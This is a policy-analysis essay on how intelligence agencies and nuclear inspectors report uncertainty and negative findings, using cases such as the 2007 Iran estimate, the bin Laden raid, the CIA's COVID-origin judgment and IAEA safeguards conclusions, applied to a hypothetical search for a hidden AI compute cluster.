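Most of the participants so far were members of the public. More than half of Wintle's participants were Australian, only 3% were American, and all had previously signed up to hear about a research project. Ministers and their staff read more intelligence reports than these participants, but they may also read them more hurriedly.

In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) reported two experiments, the first with 481 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts. Most of the non-experts preferred numbers to phrases, while the analysts were about equally split. Most people in both groups thought the numbers were more informative.

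Irwin and Mandel also asked what "likely" and "unlikely" meant, but they collected the best estimates and the upper and lower limits at different points in the session. About a quarter of the analysts and over half of the non-experts gave inconsistent answers, such as a best estimate outside their own limits. So a reader may not have a stable number in mind for a phrase. The study included only 41 analysts, too few to say exactly how much more consistent professionals are.

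*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, a larger study by Friedman and colleagues, tested whether percentages might make decision-makers too willing to act by suggesting false precision. The participants were 407 national security officials, mostly military officers, at two American military colleges.

The officials read fictional scenarios, such as a plan to rescue three hostages from a compound in Syria. In one version, some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that, if so, a raid was "very likely" to get them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead. The officials then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported the raid and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

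At one college, 199 officials read only this version. Those who saw numbers supported the raid less than those who saw phrases (an average of 4.52 compared with 5.33) and were more willing to wait (4.11 compared with 3.14).

The 208 officials at the other college also read about a drone strike and about aid to local forces, and some scenarios looked more promising than others. Numbers lowered their overall support by 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. Among 1,458 people recruited online, the drop was 0.45 points. The size of the effect is uncertain, but Friedman and colleagues found no sign that numbers made people consistently more eager to act.

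Support may have fallen because readers can combine numbers more easily than phrases. The raid frees the hostages only if they are in the compound and the rescue then works, which has a probability of 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. An official who reads "likely" and "very likely" may expect better odds than 52%. However, Friedman and colleagues did not establish why support fell, and they note that extra caution is not always an improvement.

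It is also unclear what "caution" would mean for State B. A minister reluctant to act on incomplete information might fund another year of searching or put off confronting State B about its closed military bases. The scenarios involved military action, and their main probabilities were between 50% and 80%, so they cannot show how a minister would react to a 4% chance of a hidden cluster.

Report writers may be less accurate when they use numbers. In a second experiment, officials who estimated probabilities as percentages were about 14% less accurate than those who chose phrases, because they gave more extreme answers. The difference was not significant among the better-performing half of the officials, and in Friedman's later survey, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, two minutes of training significantly improved officials' performance. These results are a reason to train analysts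 before asking them for percentages, but they do not show that phrases are any clearer to readers.

### How readers treat small chances

People asked to put a number on a low-probability phrase often choose one that is too high. Wintle's participants put "almost no chance" above its ICD 203 range of 1% to 5%. The phrase may therefore alarm a minister more than it should.

But people also use words like "unlikely" and "improbable" for things that never happen. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes research on this by Teigen and colleagues. When asked about an "improbable" exam grade, for example, people tended to think of one that no student had received, not one that a few had.

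A minister might therefore say that "almost no chance" means 8% and still plan as if State B certainly had no hidden cluster. This is a guess, because the two findings come from different people doing different tasks. If it is right, a survey in which readers only translate phrases into percentages will not detect the more dangerous mistake of treating a small chance as zero.

The order of the phrase and the number may help. The *Guidance* also describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared four ways of expressing the same probability:

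- "unlikely"
- "20% chance"
- "unlikely [20% chance]"
- "20% chance [unlikely]"

People were more inclined to choose outcomes at the very end of the possible range, or beyond it, when the probability word came first or stood alone, but not when the number did. Their answers tended to fall below the correct one when the number stood alone, but fell fairly evenly on both sides of it when the word followed the number.

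The draft for State B gives "almost no chance" first and the 4% a sentence later. On this evidence, the verifier should put the number first. The experiment tested one phrase at 20%, so the benefit at 4% is uncertain, but changing the order has no downside.

### Is it "a small chance" or "unlikely"?

Two phrases can express the same probability but lead readers to think about different things. "There is a small chance that State B has a hidden cluster" prompts the minister to consider how it might have one, while "It is unlikely that State B has a hidden cluster" prompts the minister to consider why it would not. Psychologists call this property *directionality*.

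The psychologists Teigen and Brun showed that people can make different decisions depending on which of two phrases they read, even when both phrases convey the same probability. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues summarise, some people read that there was "some possibility" that a medical treatment would work, and others read that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had judged that these phrases conveyed the same probability. Almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment when they read "some possibility".

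This creates a problem for an inspectorate that is supposed to be neutral. It could defensibly describe a 15% chance of a hidden cluster as "some possibility" or "quite doubtful". Governments that want to leave the agreement would quote "some possibility", while those that want to keep it would quote "quite doubtful". Standard scales do not fully solve this, since "unlikely" and "improbable" both draw attention to reasons the cluster would not exist.

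Numbers reduce the problem but may also remove the implied recommendation that readers want. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that phrases conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and that numbers did the reverse. A minister who wants to know whether to worry may find "4%" unhelpful. A verifier that has a recommendation and the authority to make it should state it in a separate sentence instead of hinting at it through the choice of phrase.

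Collins and Mandel also found that when a forecaster gave an event a low probability and it happened anyway, people considered the forecaster more credible if the forecast had used a number rather than words. When the event did not happen, they considered the forecaster more credible if the forecast had used words.

The closest parallel for a verifier is a report that a hidden cluster is very unlikely. A number would better protect the verifier's reputation if somebody later found a cluster, but a phrase would be better for it if nobody did. Since hidden clusters are probably rare and hard to find, it will be much more common for nobody to find one. A verifier that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to prefer phrases, even though readers understand them less well.

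### How people judge an argument from finding nothing

All these experiments concern statements about how likely something is. To accept a negative finding, readers must also accept the inference that a hidden cluster is improbable because a search did not find one. Logic textbooks often list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, with examples such as "ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't".

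The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argue that such arguments can be reasonable. Their main example is a drug that people believe is safe because tests have found no side effects. How convincing this is depends on how likely the tests were to reveal a side effect and how safe the drug seemed beforehand. The same calculation applies to the mouse and State B. In their experiments, participants were more convinced by many clean tests than by one, and their earlier beliefs also mattered. They were less convinced by an absence of side effects than by the discovery of one, which is usually sensible too.

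Encouragingly, this suggests that ordinary readers can reason about negative findings without learning the formula. But drug side effects are not deliberately hidden, whereas a state may conceal what inspectors are looking for. Readers who judge a search by the number of tests could also badly misjudge the search in State B, where hundreds of random visits or repeated satellite images may add little to the detection probability. The verifier should therefore report that probability next to any count of sites or images.

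### When a language model reads the report

A minister's staff may ask an AI system to summarise the verifier's report, and the summary could replace percentages with phrases. They may also ask the system what a probability phrase means.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to assign a probability to each of eleven phrases, ten times per phrase. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people do, but gave most of them higher probabilities than people did in the studies that Mosteller and Youtz pooled. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people.

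The models inflated "unlikely" and "improbable" by about two percentage points more than "likely" and "probable". The researchers call this difference "suggestive rather than established", because it was only borderline significant and disappeared when the models had to explain their answers. If the difference is real, "unlikely" in a model's summary will tend to stand for a higher probability than a human reader assumes, so the reader could think a hidden cluster is less likely than the model estimated.

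Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a probability and asked for a phrase, then asked the same model in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 percentage points. Four smaller models had errors of more than 26 points, which is worse than always answering 50%.

An average error of 4.5 points is small for a 60% chance but larger than State B's entire 4%. The study reports only an average over the full scale, so the error may be lower near zero. Even so, staff who use a model to summarise the report should tell it to copy probabilities exactly.

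The study is limited because it used a single wording for each type of question, showed the models isolated phrases and compared them with people surveyed decades ago. Newer models have also come out since. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) likewise found that most models rank such phrases as people do. As Petridis and colleagues summarise, that earlier work also found that models assign a higher probability to the same phrase when they already rate the statement it describes as true. This effect is much larger in models than in people, and tests of isolated phrases cannot show it. A model trained on a lot of news coverage accusing State B of cheating might therefore assign "unlikely" a higher probability than the verifier intended.

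### Rewriting the estimate for State B

Taken together, these experiments would change the draft in several ways. An American intelligence service could write:

> We estimate about a 4% chance (between 2% and 7%) that State B has an undeclared cluster of just over 10,000 H100-equivalents, and about a 96% chance that it does not. In standard intelligence terms, there is "almost no chance" of such a cluster. Our range is wide because we had to guess how hard State B would try to hide one.

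The estimate now comes before the phrase, with its own range beside it. Giving both the 4% and the 96% is meant to make the minister consider both possibilities, whichever one the wording emphasizes.

The last sentence is there because a range may not make readers feel uncertain. In an experiment on official statistics, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, people who were told in numbers how uncertain a current figure was rated its uncertainty at 3.70, almost the same as the control group's 3.72, while those who were told in words rated it at 4.54. The verifier can explain in words why it is unsure without relying on words to express the probability.

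Some organisations will resist using percentages. Friedman and colleagues note that the DIA, which had tried them in 1976, told its analysts in 2015 not to use them to express likelihood. But resistance can fade. Barnes led the Canadian unit whose forecasts he later studied with Mandel, and over several years he had its analysts write phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". He reported that they objected at first, then got used to it and paid more attention to their estimates. This is one manager's account of his own reform, so it shows that the practice is workable but doesn't establish how much it helped readers.

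Printing the numerical range beside the probability phrase has by far the best support, because it improved understanding in three studies, one of them covering 24 countries. The evidence for putting the number first is much weaker. Giving the chances both for and against a cluster is a reasonable precaution, but none of these experiments tested it. None included serving ministers, and few examined probabilities below 5%. No participant had to decide what to do after reading that a search for something hidden had found nothing.

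## Stating confidence separately from likelihood

The estimate for State B ends with the reason its range is wide. American intelligence reports usually express this kind of doubt with a confidence level of low, moderate or high.

A confidence level can show how State B differs from State C, even though the verifier puts the chance of a hidden cluster at about 4% in both. In State B, analysts started at 10% and lowered their estimate after a year of searching. In State C, nobody has searched, and analysts chose 4% because the country has bought few AI chips and has kept its other agreements.

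A minister who has to rely on both countries today faces the same risk from each. But if a sceptical legislator asks what the 4% is based on, the minister can cite a search in State B but only general impressions of State C. Friedman and Zeckhauser give a medical example in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*. One doctor tells a patient that she almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease, because hardly anyone has it. Another tells her the same after many tests, and can defend the judgment without relying on what he assumed beforehand.

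### A rule without definitions

ODNI's ICD 203 tells analysts to give both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgment. Under the directive, confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of sources, and on how well the analysts understand the topic. The directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence.

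It does bar analysts from putting a confidence level in the same sentence as a likelihood. "We have high confidence that a hidden cluster is unlikely" breaks the rule, and a hurried reader could confuse the "high" with the "unlikely". The analyst should instead write, "A hidden cluster is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgment."

The rule grew out of complaints from senior readers, according to a National Intelligence University research paper that ODNI (2024) released and that covers events up to April 2019. In 2013, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered separate statements of confidence and likelihood in the president's daily briefing and in products of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the National Intelligence Estimates. The rule became part of ICD 203 in January 2015. The paper reports that the confusion continued and that agencies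 were still issuing new guidance in December 2018.

This is not surprising, since agencies disagreed about what the levels meant. Most used the same three levels, and all gave most weight to source quality, but some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be trying to deceive them. An agency that looked only at sources might have high confidence in its estimate for State B, because satellite images and grid records are good sources, while one that also considered deception might have low confidence, because State B would be trying to hide its cluster. The paper also found that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default for most reports, which makes the level even less informative.

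The paper gives an example of a pairing it calls nonsensical, a low-confidence judgment that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. The objection is reasonable for an invasion, since an analyst with poor evidence should rarely be almost certain that something so unusual will happen. It is weaker for a negative finding. Most countries probably have no hidden cluster, so an analyst can sensibly call one very unlikely in State C while admitting that the evidence is limited.

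Officials have stated confidence separately from likelihood in practice. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush on a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. As Friedman and Zeckhauser recount, Hayden had no doubt that it was part of a weapons program. But his agency had found no other parts of the program, such as a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel, so he could offer this judgment only with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy required an imminent threat and low confidence made it hard to argue that there was one.

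### What "confidence" can mean

Friedman and Zeckhauser think one scale can't work because "confidence" covers three different things.

| Component | What it describes | In State B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of available evidence | How far the estimate rests on evidence about this case instead of prior beliefs | The search helped, but the answer still depends heavily on the prior |
| Range of reasonable opinion | How widely informed people could disagree | Someone who starts at 30% instead of 10% ends at 14.6% instead of 4.3% |
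| Responsiveness to new information | How much the estimate could change with further work | It depends on what the verifier can still inspect |

These components often differ for the same judgment. Climate scientists run detailed simulations, so their forecasts rest on a lot of evidence, but the results still vary from model to model. Conversely, any estimate of the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 is speculative, but another month of study probably wouldn't change it much.

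To test whether decision-makers care about these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 national security professionals at the National War College in 2016. Just over half were American military officers, and the rest were civilian officials or foreign officers. Participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot. For the rescue, analysts gave a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in a certain compound. Participants also learned whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment. The researchers varied each of these details at random.

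Participants rated whether to act, whether to gather more information, whether acting would be ethically problematic, and whether it would be hard to defend in public. Each component affected at least two of these four ratings. Responsiveness mattered most for the choice between acting and waiting. The table shows average support for gathering more information on a seven-point scale.

| | Assessment could change | Assessment unlikely to change |
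|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Participants were keen to wait when they might learn more by doing so. Even when they probably wouldn't learn more, they were reluctant to act if the analysts disagreed. That reluctance is understandable, but waiting is a poor response to a disagreement that more evidence won't settle.

The experiment shows that officials can use this information when someone states it explicitly. It did not test whether they can infer it from the word "moderate" alone, which seems unlikely. Friedman and Zeckhauser also caution that the effects may not be the same size in real decisions, where officials face many other pressures.

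Writers seem able to make the distinctions too. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their confidence in each of the three ways on a five-point scale. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. Their ratings also differed in consistent ways from question to question, which suggests they weren't answering at random.

### Iran's halted weapons program

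In November 2007, American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear program. They stated its key judgments, reprinted in *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), with different levels of confidence.

| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Iran halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003 | High |
| The halt lasted at least several years | High |
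| The halt covered the whole weapons program | Moderate (Energy Department and National Intelligence Council) |
| Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran was at least keeping the option of nuclear weapons open | Moderate to high |
| Iran had probably imported some weapons-usable material | Low |

The two judgments made with moderate confidence most resemble negative findings. Good sources can report that a known project has stopped, but it is harder to establish that no other project exists or that nobody has quietly restarted the old one. Treverton adds that the National Intelligence Council was not sure it would quickly detect a restart. Critics asked how long detecting a restart would take if the agencies had needed four years to learn of the halt.

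The estimate explained its terms in a box. High confidence generally meant that the information was good or that the issue allowed a solid judgment. A high-confidence judgment could still be wrong, but the estimate didn't give the chance of that. Wheaton, in *Looking at the Fine Print*, objects to the statement that Iran "will not be technically capable" of making enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. The statement has a confidence level but no likelihood, so a reader cannot tell whether the agencies meant 70% or 99%. The State Department's "high confidence" judgment on New START also lacks a likelihood.

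Wheaton also cites research by his student Mike Lyden on about 40 years of estimates. Statements that used words of probability were right about 75% of the time, while those phrased as certainties were right only about half the time. Wheaton gave these results partly from memory, and the two kinds of statement may have addressed different questions. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that analysts leave out the likelihood only when they can safely do so.

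The agencies wrote the estimate for officials who knew the subject, but Bush decided to release the key judgments a few days after they approved it. The public reacted mostly to the opening clause about the halt. Mother Jones' *New Iran NIE Shocker* suggested the report should have had the headline "Iran halted nuclear weapons program in 2003". Iran's president called the estimate a great victory, and Bush later wrote that support for new sanctions had faded.

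A footnote excluded Iran's declared enrichment of uranium from the term "nuclear weapons program". Yet enrichment was the main target of the sanctions and would largely determine how soon Iran could build a bomb. The agencies had high confidence in their answer to a narrow question, and many readers applied that confidence to the much broader question of whether Iran was still a nuclear threat. The main findings held up, and senior intelligence officials were still repeating them in early 2012.

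Treverton thinks the key judgments should have opened with a prominent warning about what they left out. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, suggested a pie chart of everything the government wanted to know. It would give more important questions larger slices and show how much the agencies knew about each. A chart for State B could give clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents a larger slice than those just over 10,000. The minister would then see that the verifier knows most about the largest clusters, which are the most important.

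### Was bin Laden in the compound?

In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers disagreed about how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes a meeting at which the leader of the CIA team hunting him put the probability at 95%. Most people said about 80%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. A "red team", whose job was to challenge the evidence, said 40% or, in some accounts, 30%. Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

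Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that such a list always implies a single number. Suppose you draw a marble from one of two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%, and you don't know which is which. Your chance of drawing a red marble is 60%, the average of the two. If you think you are twice as likely to have the 80% urn, your chance is 67%. In the same way, if estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, the right answer is their average, about 69%.

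The estimates probably didn't deserve equal weight. The red team had instructions to be sceptical, so its figure deserved less weight, and leaving it out raises the average to 78%. The team leader may have been too attached to evidence that their own team had collected. Friedman and Zeckhauser think analysts should make these adjustments themselves, because decision-makers aren't trained to make them, have no special knowledge of the intelligence and often don't know the people advising them.

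Averaging also assumes that everyone has seen the same evidence. Morell said this was true of the bin Laden debate and attributed the disagreement to past experience. His own work on the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. But in State B, one team might study satellite images while another studies power records. Suppose both start with a 10% probability that there is a hidden cluster, use methods that would detect 60% and 50% of such clusters, and find nothing. Their separate estimates are then 4.3% and 5.3%, which average 4.8%. But if the methods work independently, the two results together lower the probability to 2.2%. The verifier should therefore combine the evidence, because averaging the teams' conclusions discards some of it.

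It is unclear whether a single figure would have satisfied Obama. Friedman and Zeckhauser say that he settled on about 50/50, which would mean that he gave too much weight to the least credible estimates. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, rejects this reading and thinks Obama meant that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. If Kay is right, an estimate of 69% would not have given Obama the knowledge he felt he lacked.

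In a radio interview published by WUSF (2014), Friedman said the clearest briefing would have given one weighted likelihood and, separately, how confident people were in it. In their paper, he and Zeckhauser suggest expressing that confidence as how much the estimate could change. They imagine three situations in which analysts currently put the chance at 70%.

| Prospects for new information | What analysts might believe in a month |
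|---|---|
| No new sources | 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally likely |
| Some new evidence | 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (a 20% chance) or certain that he is not there (a 5% chance) |
| Possibly decisive evidence | Certain that he is there (a 35% chance), certain that he is not (a 15% chance) or still 70% (a 50% chance) |

The possible future estimates average 70% in every row, as they should, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should already have raised it. But waiting is much more attractive if decisive evidence may arrive. When Obama first heard about the compound in fall 2010, he asked for other ways to learn who lived there. By the following spring, officials had run out of practical ways to find out, and each week of delay gave bin Laden another chance to leave.

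Bin Laden turned out to be there. This doesn't show that 95% was the right estimate or that 40% was foolish, since events with a 40% chance happen often.

### A low-confidence answer on COVID-19

On January 25, 2025, the CIA said it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was "more likely than a natural origin" (HealthDay, *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low*, 2025).

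The CIA put the confidence level and the likelihood in one sentence. ICD 203 prohibits this in analytic reports, but the rule may not have applied because the sentence came from a spokesperson. "More likely" could mean 51% or 90%, and a standard phrase such as "likely" would have narrowed the range.

"Low confidence" was ambiguous too. Fortune (2025) explained that the term suggests the evidence is "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory", which are different problems. Officials told reporters that the question might never be resolved, because the Chinese authorities were not cooperating. The evidence was weak, but further work was unlikely to change the answer much. A policymaker can't tell from a rating of "low" alone whether it is worth waiting for more evidence.

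The CIA reached its new judgment by re-examining existing intelligence. For years it had said that it could not reach a conclusion. Then, according to KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*, its director, William Burns, asked for a clear determination in the last weeks of the Biden administration. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reports that the new director, John Ratcliffe, then ordered the judgment's release. Ratcliffe had already said in 2023 that a lab leak was the only theory supported by "science, intelligence, and common sense", according to Manila Bulletin's *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*.

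The change may therefore come as much from the request for an answer as from the analysis. Something similar could happen in State B if a minister rejects "we cannot tell" and demands a yes or no. The verifier should then say it has no new evidence, or readers will assume it does.

Some readers will ignore the confidence level anyway. Science Feedback's *Did CIA conclude SARS-CoV-2 came from Chinese lab* criticised the Daily Mail for its headline that the CIA now said COVID "DID" come from a Chinese lab.

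### Confidence in a clean search

Confidence in a negative finding should reflect how far off the detection probability could be and how much one more inspection could change the result.

State B's range of 2% to 7% is wide because the detection probability could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Suppose another verifier had tested its methods on deliberately hidden data centers and could narrow the detection probability to between 55% and 65%. With the same prior of 10%, its range would be 3.7% to 4.8%. Both verifiers would report about 4%, but the second would have a much better basis for it.

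The verifier should include the chance that its methods don't work against State B at all, since test results alone won't reveal it. An intelligence service that gives a final probability should also say how sure it is of its prior. If the prior could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the same search leaves a probability between 2.1% and 9.1%, even if the detection probability is exactly 60%. The minister needs to know that the printed range of 2% to 7% assumes a prior of 10%.

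How much another inspection could change the estimate depends on where the remaining risk is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that State B, if it had a hidden cluster, would have put it on one of the two closed military bases, and that the detection probability of 60% already allows for this. The bases then account for half of the 40% chance that the search would miss a cluster. If State B opened them and inspectors were certain to recognise any cluster there, there would be about a 2% chance of finding one. If they found nothing, the estimate would fall from 4.3% to 2.2%. Another round of satellite images might change the estimate very little.

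An agency that has to use a confidence level could base it on the first of these questions. For example, it could call its confidence high if the top of the range is less than 1.5 times the bottom, and low if the top is more than three times the bottom. Confidence in State B's range would then be rated low, and confidence in the range from the better-tested method would be rated high. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but readers could at least see what they were.

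"Low confidence" would not mean that the estimate is probably wrong. Even if the search had been useless, the probability would only return to the prior of 10%. A minister who reads "almost no chance" followed by "low confidence" may not realise this, so the verifier should put the reason beside the rating.

### Would a range be enough?

Agencies could replace confidence levels with ranges, which already show how far off an estimate could be. There is a good case for this, because the levels have no shared definition, whereas the Illinois volunteers gave narrower estimates when they saw a narrower range. The National Intelligence University paper lists replacing the levels as one option, alongside better guidance, more rigorous levels, and doing nothing, but doesn't choose between them.

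Friedman and Zeckhauser's argument about urns points to a limit of ranges. If a minister has to decide immediately and no value in the range is more plausible than another, "20% to 100%" and "50% to 70%" both amount to 60%. The wider range matters mainly because narrowing it may be worth the effort, but the range doesn't show whether it can be narrowed. The verifier in State B might narrow its range by running a hiding exercise, while there may be little left to try on the origin of COVID-19.

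A range also doesn't show where the doubt comes from. Two analysts who disagree about State B's intentions could produce a range of 2% to 7%, and so could one analyst with an untested method. The source matters when a government is deciding whether to act. A 60% chance of a hidden cluster is a weak basis for sanctions if it comes mostly from State B's reputation, and a stronger one if it comes from customs records of missing chips. Ranges can also be too narrow because the people who choose them are often overconfident.

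Ranges should therefore replace confidence levels as the way to show how far off an estimate could be, but the verifier still needs a sentence on what the estimate is based on and another on what could change it. ICD 203 appears to allow this. It tells analysts to explain their confidence, but its rule about sentences applies only if they use a level. The American service could follow its estimate of "about a 4% chance (between 2% and 7%)" with:

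> This range assumes that, before we searched, the chance of a hidden cluster was 10%. It is wide because we have never tested our methods on a cluster that somebody was trying to hide. If State B let us inspect its two closed military bases and we found nothing, our estimate would fall to about 2%. More satellite images would probably not change it.

If the service's rules require a confidence level, it can add "We have low confidence in this estimate" as a separate sentence and define "low".

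## How nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors report that nothing undeclared was found

An international inspectorate has much less freedom in wording its findings than an American intelligence service, which can explain its 4% for State B at whatever length it needs. The IAEA sums up a year's work on each country in one of a few standard sentences, none of which gives a probability, a range or a confidence level.

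### What each IAEA conclusion claims

The IAEA works under safeguards agreements, in which a state lets inspectors check that it isn't using nuclear material for weapons. Most are comprehensive agreements, which cover all the nuclear material in the country. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

The table shows the IAEA's conclusions for the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The 2024 figures come from the IAEA. Most of the 2025 figures come from El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual statement.

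| What the IAEA concluded | States in 2024 | States in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 | 75 |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (Additional Protocol in force) | 61 | 63 |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (no Additional Protocol in force) | 31 | 32 |
| The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | 3 |
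| Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as agreed (the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 5 | 5 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities at some facilities, with no conclusion for the others (Iran) | 0 | 1 |
| No conclusion | 15 | 11 |

The first row, the broader conclusion, covers material that a state never declared, so it amounts to saying that no secret weapons material exists. The next two rows cover only what the state declared. The sentence about its declared material could still be true if the state were enriching undeclared uranium in a secret plant.

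The IAEA's claim for India, Israel and Pakistan is even narrower. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, but the IAEA can truthfully report that the items under safeguards there "remained in peaceful activities", because the weapons program is not among those items.

The number of states with some kind of conclusion is a poor guide to how much the inspectors know. It rose from 175 in 2024 to 179 in 2025, but El Balad reports that the four states that left the bottom row did so by amending outdated agreements. The other rows for 2025 account for 189 of the 190 states, so the 179 appear to include Iran, where the agency could no longer verify about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

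### How access limits the conclusion

Under a comprehensive agreement alone, inspectors mostly visit places that the state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside the sites they had been inspecting. Governments responded by creating the Additional Protocol.

Inspectors used this extra access in Iran in 2020, while the country was still applying its protocol. According to Crisis Group, they went to one of two undeclared locations that had raised concern and took environmental samples. Such samples can contain traces of uranium long after the work that left them has ended.

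The IAEA draws the broader conclusion only for states that have both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and not for all of those. In 2025, it was still evaluating whether 63 of the 138 such states had undeclared material. The 32 states without a protocol could get only the conclusion about declared material, however trustworthy they were.

A state for which the IAEA draws no conclusion isn't necessarily under suspicion either. The 11 states in the bottom row have old versions of a simplified agreement that the IAEA designed in 1974 for countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that the old text suspends the state's duty to submit an initial report on its material and the agency's right to verify it. Many of these countries are probably among the least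 likely in the world to have a secret enrichment plant, but the IAEA can't check, so it draws no conclusion. An intelligence service could still give a low probability, as it did for State C, because it can rely on its prior.

The rule applies even when the state is not to blame, so Ukraine gets the same wording as a state that has been slow to answer inspectors' questions. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the IAEA could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because conditions outside Ukrainian control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material. It adds that the agency had found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern.

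### What "no indication" means

To reach the broader conclusion, the IAEA first finds no indication that the state diverted declared nuclear material or had any undeclared material or activities. It then concludes that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. Because the finding describes only the information the agency has, how well it supports the conclusion about the country depends on whether the agency would have noticed a secret program.

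The IAEA has a procedure for deciding where to look in states that already have the broader conclusion. A group of specialists lists what the agency calls *acquisition paths*, the ways a state could obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting declared uranium, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. The group then estimates how long each path would take and classifies it as near term (up to two years), medium term (two to five) or long term (five or more).

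To keep these estimates consistent, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a model undeclared facility, with standard times for processing a *significant quantity* of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. The agency sets a performance target for detecting each step on a path, and it sets higher detection goals for short paths that involve sensitive material or technology. The specialists then choose which inspections to carry out and how often. For the undeclared steps, they rely on visits under the Additional Protocol and on analysis at headquarters.

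By mid-2025, the agency had used the latest version of this procedure for 45 states. It reports that the results were "consistent, well documented, and reproducible". That consistency shows that the agency treats states alike, but not that it would detect a secret plant, since inspectors following the same procedure can miss the same thing in every state. For almost all the states, the expected number of inspections and other visits stayed the same or fell. The agency may be using its visits better, but it has not shown how often the new approach would detect a hidden facility.

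"No indication" therefore means that specialists reviewed the available information in a standard way and found nothing that pointed to hidden activity. Readers can't tell from the phrase how much information there was. Suppose two states receive the broader conclusion in the same published sentence, but inspectors had a 90% chance of finding a secret enrichment plant in the first state if there was one, and only a 30% chance in the second. Someone who started with a 5% probability that each state had such a plant should end at about 0.5% for the first and 3.6% for the second.

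A favourable conclusion can also change later inspections. According to Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, the broader conclusion lets the IAEA apply "integrated safeguards" in the United Arab Emirates, which streamline its verification work. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but if it means fewer inspections, the IAEA could report the same conclusion the following year after a less thorough search.

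### Iran in June 2026

Israel and the United States bombed several Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. It later regained access to sites the attacks had not affected, but stopped work again when new attacks began on February 28, 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated June 4, shows how the agency writes when it cannot give assurance.

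Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. Between the February attacks and the June report, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant, whose three units count as three of the 22. The agency says it could not fulfil its obligations at the other 19.

It then treats three questions separately and sets a different condition for answering each.

| Question | The IAEA's position | What it needs from Iran |
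|---|---|---|
| Has Iran diverted declared material? | It cannot conclude that there has been no diversion | Reports on the damaged facilities and their material, and access to check them |
| Does Iran have undeclared material or activities? | It cannot give credible assurance that there are none | Implementation of the Additional Protocol, which Iran stopped applying in February 2021 |
| Is the nuclear program exclusively peaceful? | It cannot give assurance that it is | Help in resolving old questions about undeclared locations and material |

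These answers are more useful than a single rating of "low confidence". A minister can see that letting inspectors back into the bombed plants would help with the first question but leave the second largely open. The conditions also show what new information could change the estimate, which is part of what Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted to know about any estimate. But the agency doesn't say how much each step would help or how likely diversion is in the meantime.

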